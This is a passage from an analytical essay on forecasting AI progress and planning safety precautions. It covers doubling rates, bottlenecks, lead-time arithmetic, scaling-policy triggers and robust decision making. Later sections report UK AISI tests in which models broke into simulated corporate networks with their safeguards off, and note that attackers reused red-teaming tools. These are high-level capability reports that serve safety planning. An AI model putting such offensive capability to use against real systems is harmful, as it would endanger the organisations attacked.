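| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
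| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of these methods draw on the same company's data or on METR's study of it. If those sources are misleading, the dates will be wrong together. The result is also sensitive to METR's estimate. Using 1.4 instead of 2, which is the figure when other companies' models are included, the same calculation gives an AI effect of about 1.3. It gives about 2.3 at one end of METR's range and about 1.1 at the other, which would hardly have been a reason to rewrite a forecast.

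### Learning or instability?

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so the revisions alone don't show poor forecasting. They would if someone could have predicted the direction of the next revision in advance. If Kokotajlo had expected in April that he would favor an earlier date by August, he should have moved his date in April.

All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. This is weak evidence of bias, since three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. The group had also moved its dates later in 2025, which is why the April post carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The November surprise is more informative because Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had missed it, though even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen. They list some possible explanations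 and call the analysis highly preliminary. Until they know which part of the model failed, they can't be confident that they have fixed it.

Some of the instability comes from the subject itself. In the feedback example, changing $r$ from 0.9 to 0.8 brings the tenth doubling forward by a year, and the data can barely distinguish those values. Even a perfectly rational forecaster would keep moving the date by large amounts, so the revisions look like real learning about a quantity that remains very hard to estimate. Someone planning around the November date should expect it to move again, but not necessarily to an earlier date.

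### The case for bottlenecks

The opposing view is that research has parts AI can't speed up much. New methods need experiments, experiments need chips, and a training run takes as long as it takes. If a fraction $f$ of research time goes on work that AI makes $x$ times as fast, and the rest stays the same, research as a whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/x}$$

times as fast. With $f$ at one half, AI that works ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and infinitely fast AI only doubles it. This is also why Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger thing than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In this example, it would require AI to make the faster half of the work nearly six times as fast.

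Chips are getting more plentiful, but their supply won't necessarily keep up with the number of AI researchers. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. A million extra AI researchers would still have to share those chips, and just running them would take up many of the chips. Data could run short too, especially for skills where a computer can't check the answers and models can't easily make their own practice material.

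Checking results is a less obvious bottleneck. Epoch AI's staff had to go through every result in their experiment because they couldn't trust the write-ups. If people must check all the research that AI produces, the time this takes limits the pace of research, however fast the AI works.

None of this shows that a bottleneck is close. Better research taste would get more out of each experiment, so a shortage of chips would matter less. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

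But a bottleneck can be invisible at first. Suppose that half of research time initially goes to work that gets twice as fast with every doubling of capability, and the other half to work that never speeds up. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.5, as it would with a constant $r$ of 0.75, so a forecaster who had seen only these two doublings could not tell which case applied. With a constant $r$, ten doublings take about 23 months, and the formula gives infinite capability at month 24. With the bottleneck, ten doublings take 36 months, and the time per doubling levels off at about 3 months.

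## Planning with forecasts of limited accuracy

Planners can't wait for forecasters to agree on whether a bottleneck in AI research is close. Often they don't have to, because the right choice is the same whichever forecast is correct. A forecast is accurate enough for a decision if its likely error would not change the choice, or if planners will notice the error early enough to correct it.

A planner in early 2026, when the best AI systems had a 50% time horizon of roughly 8 hours, might want a precaution in place before the horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That 20-fold increase is about 4.3 doublings, which would take 17 months at one doubling every 4 months, or 30 months at one every 7. The rates that Greenblatt reported in 2025 covered nearly the same range. What she should do depends on the precaution's *lead time*, the time it takes to put in place after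 she decides on it.

| Lead time | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months to spare | 24 months to spare | Wait |
| 12 months | 5 months to spare | 18 months to spare | Wait |
| 24 months | 7 months late already | 6 months to spare | Depends on the rate |
| 36 months | 19 months late already | 6 months late already | Start now |

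The disagreement about rates matters only for precautions with lead times between 17 and 30 months. Someone whose precaution takes three years can start without resolving it.

Other errors can be large without changing the decision. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the true starting point was 3.5 hours or 18 hours instead of 8, the fast rate gives 22 months or 12. Both are shorter than 24 months, so a planner who trusts the fast rate should start the two-year precaution in either case.

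With the two-year precaution, she has six months to spare under the slow rate, but she probably couldn't tell by then which rate is right. The horizon would be about 23 hours at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one, and METR's estimates for single models were too uncertain at the time to separate the two. The two forecasts don't differ by a factor of 2.3 until month 11.

Some forecasting errors become clear early enough for planners to adjust. By 5 March, Cotra had publicly doubted her January forecast, so anyone who had used it to plan a precaution that takes six months still had time to change the plan.

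### Acting on a best estimate

The simplest way to plan is to subtract the lead time from the most likely date. This works well if being a month late is about as bad as being a month early, which may be true for a company deciding when to buy solar panels but usually isn't for safety precautions.

Suppose each month of being ready too early costs $c_e$, and each month of being late costs $c_l$. The cheapest date to be ready is the one for which

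$$P(\text{needed before that date}) = \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_l}.$$

If being a month late is ten times as bad as being a month early, the right-hand side is 1/11. The planner should aim for a date that has only a 9% chance of being too late, which can be years before the most likely date. In the two-rate example, she should start the two-year precaution now if she gives the fast rate more than a 9% chance. Advisers who disagree about whether that chance is 30% or 70% should both recommend starting now.

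This rule depends on the early end of the forecast, where AI forecasters have done badly, as they did with the Millennium Problems. A planner could move every date forward to allow for this, but she would then have to forecast how long the forecasters' bias will last.

To judge whether the precaution will work, she also needs a conditional forecast, such as how many serious cyberattacks will happen if the government licenses powerful models. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him they still thought AI systems were worse at conditional questions than top human forecasters.

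Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may be most likely to license models when attacks are already rising, so attacks could be higher in the futures with licences even if licences reduce them. Separating the effect of licences from the conditions that prompt them requires a causal forecast, which nobody can check by rerunning history. The institute is therefore trying its methods on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The game is a sensible place to begin, though success there would be only preliminary evidence about real governments.

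### Looking for a plan that holds up

In the early 1980s RAND, an American research institute, was building elaborate computer simulations of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the coming conflict while the British fleet was still sailing south. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions.

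*Robust decision making*, a method that grew out of such debates at RAND, gives one answer. A model that can't say which future will happen can still show which plans would fail in which futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". The procedure goes like this:

1. The people affected agree on their goals, the available actions, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
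2. Analysts run each plan through the model in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. They work out how likely those conditions would have to be before another plan became the better choice.
5. They revise the plans, often by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if the signs appear, and run everything again.

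One common way to compare plans is by *regret*. If $C(s,f)$ is the cost of plan $s$ in future $f$, its regret is

$$R(s,f) = C(s,f) - \min_{s'} C(s',f),$$

the extra cost compared with the best plan for that future. A cautious planner picks the plan whose worst regret is smallest. Another rule is to pick the plan whose regret stays below some limit in the most futures.

In this invented example, the two-year precaution costs 50 to build, including 10 for the first year's groundwork. As before, each early month costs 1 and each late month costs 10. In a third future, progress stalls, and the planner pays only for what she has built. She can start now, start in six months, or do only the groundwork and decide at month 12, when the two rates should be barely distinguishable. Splitting the work this way adds 2 to the cost.

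| Plan | Fast rate | Slow rate | Progress stalls | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 120 | 56 | 50 | 38 |
| Start in six months | 180 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Groundwork first, then decide | 122 | 52 | 12 | 2 |

The third plan is close to the cheapest under both rates, though it isn't the cheapest under either. This depends on the groundwork being cheap. If the groundwork cost 45 of the 50, stopping at month 12 would save almost nothing.

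Real applications use many more futures. In 2000 Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies as ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they chose 1,611 futures that were as different as possible while still fitting about fifty years of economic data. A combination of taxes and subsidies had the smallest worst-case regret and did well in the most futures.

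A planner who uses this method doesn't need agreed probabilities but must still set a range for each uncertainty. Robalino and Lempert assumed that new technologies would not spread faster than the fastest past case. A similar limit on AI progress, set in early 2024, would have excluded the pace that followed. Kauffman's objection also applies, because all 1,611 futures vary the same 30 inputs. Adding more runs would not test a future that depends on something nobody thought of.

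### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A *trigger* is an observable result, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action. Anthropic based its safety policy on this idea in September 2023. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, says that the company also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

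Triggers are attractive because nobody has to forecast when the result will come. But the time between the warning and the harm has to be longer than the lead time. If the trigger is $k$ doublings below the dangerous level, each doubling takes $T$ months, the precaution takes $L$ months, and testing and deciding take $d$ months, then the planner needs

$$kT > L + d.$$

A planner who uses a trigger doesn't need to forecast when a danger will arrive, but she still needs to estimate how fast the horizon is growing. Suppose the danger begins at a 160-hour horizon, the precaution takes two years, and testing takes two months. The trigger then has to be set at about 12 hours if the horizon doubles every 7 months, and below 2 hours if it doubles every 4 months. If she chooses the lower trigger and the slower rate turns out to be right, it will go off about 20 months sooner than necessary.

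She also has to be able to tell when the result has happened. In a review of its first two and a half years with the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

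OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking, defined partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When early tests of its Astra model could not rule this level out, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards to match, without waiting to be sure. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out is much better than waiting for certainty, though it will cause more false alarms.

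A company that sets its own triggers can also change them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework just after Astra had come close to the threshold. In February, Anthropic had separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and had added nonbinding public goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic in effect replies that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. That may be true, and a policy from 2023 was bound to need changes. But by July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, so an outside planner shouldn't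 treat today's version as a promise about what the company will do in two years.

### How much warning did the test networks give?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and checks whether AI models can break into them. Its results are a good test of triggers because it reported a clear first success by a model and then a much more serious one.

The first came in April 2026, on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first scouting to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three tries out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version then succeeded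 in 6 of 10, and also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

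There are reasons not to read this as a forecast of real break-ins. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, AI went from breaking into a weak network to breaking into a hardened one in about seven months, counting to the November test. The capability may have arrived sooner, since OpenAI judged in September that Astra met its Critical threshold.

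Seven months is long enough to install updates, tighten access to accounts or train staff, but too short to replace old equipment or pass most laws. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, so anyone who had waited for the April result before commissioning the next test would have spent most of those seven months preparing it.

Results on Zero Energy also went from no successes to only successes between one generation of models and the next, so a pass-or-fail trigger would have given no warning. The Last Ones was more useful as a warning because AISI also counted steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished it but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so a planner counting steps could have seen that a full success was getting close.

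Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing have also changed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections. A trigger set three doublings below a dangerous level would have seemed to give 24 months of warning in November, but about 14 in February.

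### From capability to harm

The delay between a laboratory result and actual harm gives planners extra time. Criminals mostly can't use a leading company's model with its safeguards off, but they can use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, though the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the latest jumps.

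In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and said "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 22 September there were record numbers of security patches but no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November officials still hadn't seen such a rise (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise "since September" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

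So the June warning was right, and it came about three months before the attacks began to grow. A trigger based on the attacks would have been at least two months late, because the agency took that long to recognise the rise.

The attackers also used methods that AISI had not been testing for. They applied cheap open models and existing hacking tools to well-known weaknesses. A planner watching only for the first AI able to break into a hardened network would have been looking for the wrong threat in September.

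### Resilience

Planners can also prepare for trouble in general and worry less about when it will come. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They are sceptical of drastic policies based on uncertain forecasts, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because one leak could defeat the restriction. They would rather make society resilient through measures such as better defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

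Computer security illustrates their case well. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames the coming risk on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated "for far too long", and says AI hasn't created new ways to attack. Fixing those weaknesses also stops human hackers, so it is worth doing under every forecast in the table of lead times. AI also helps with the repairs. The developers of Linux, the free operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

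Planning for resilience still requires a rough forecast. To choose between new software, backup generators and more nurses, a hospital with a fixed budget needs to know roughly which failures are becoming more likely and how strong attackers will be. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and attacks on it still succeeded in every completed run. Those practices would probably have been enough against the attacks of autumn 2026, but they may not be enough against an attacker with next year's open models.

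Speed is also a problem. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies to hospitals and banks, while criminals can change tools in an afternoon. Dave Chismon of the NCSC similarly warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* was warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Resilience, like any other precaution, takes time to build, so planners who choose it still have to compare its lead time with a forecast.

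### Enabling instead of predicting

Koppl, Kauffman and their colleagues argue that if nobody can list what an economy will produce, policymakers should try to enable people to create and adapt instead of steering towards a predicted result. This might mean supporting many small experiments, making it easy to start a company, or letting outside researchers search AI systems for problems their makers haven't thought of.

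This advice is good where most surprises are welcome and the bad ones are small. It is riskier in computer security. The NCSC found that the attackers of autumn 2026 were using software "originally designed for red teaming", in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Making such tools widely available helped criminals as much as defenders.

An enabling policy therefore needs at least a broad forecast of use, covering whether a new tool is likely to be more useful to people who build things or to people who break them. Kauffman's argument does not rule out such broad forecasts.

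### Politics is harder to forecast

All these ways of planning involve other people's reactions, which have been harder to forecast than the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and his estimate of the size of 2024's largest training run was close. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but neither happened as he described.

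Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that extrapolating trends cannot predict how the public will react to a frightening incident or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

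Two scenarios involving the same forecaster are a small sample. The division between technical and social predictions isn't perfectly clean either. One prediction that Nardo counts as mostly technical, that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings, is at least partly about society. And forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on employment by 2026. Nardo also criticizes *AI 2027* for being less precise than the 2021 scenario even though it looked only two years ahead. That could just as well be an improvement, because a forecaster who has learned how uncertain the future is ought to give wider ranges.

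The basic claim still seems right, and it matters to a planner because politics enters through the lead time. A two-year precaution may consist of one year of engineering and one year of getting a law passed. Suppose she is unsure of the date of the danger by 6 months and of the lead time by 12, both as standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the error in the time to spare is

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 12^2} \approx 13.4 \text{ months}.$$

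A perfect capability forecast would reduce this only to 12. She would do better to make the lead time shorter and more certain. For instance, she could get the law passed now with a trigger written into it, so that only the engineering is left when the trigger is met.

She could also try to delay the danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards under which developers would have to show that safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold. If everyone followed such a rule, a warning would no longer have to come two years ahead, because progress would stop until the precaution was ready. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who would enforce the rule and whether rival companies and countries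 would accept it, and Nardo thinks people are bad at forecasting such things.
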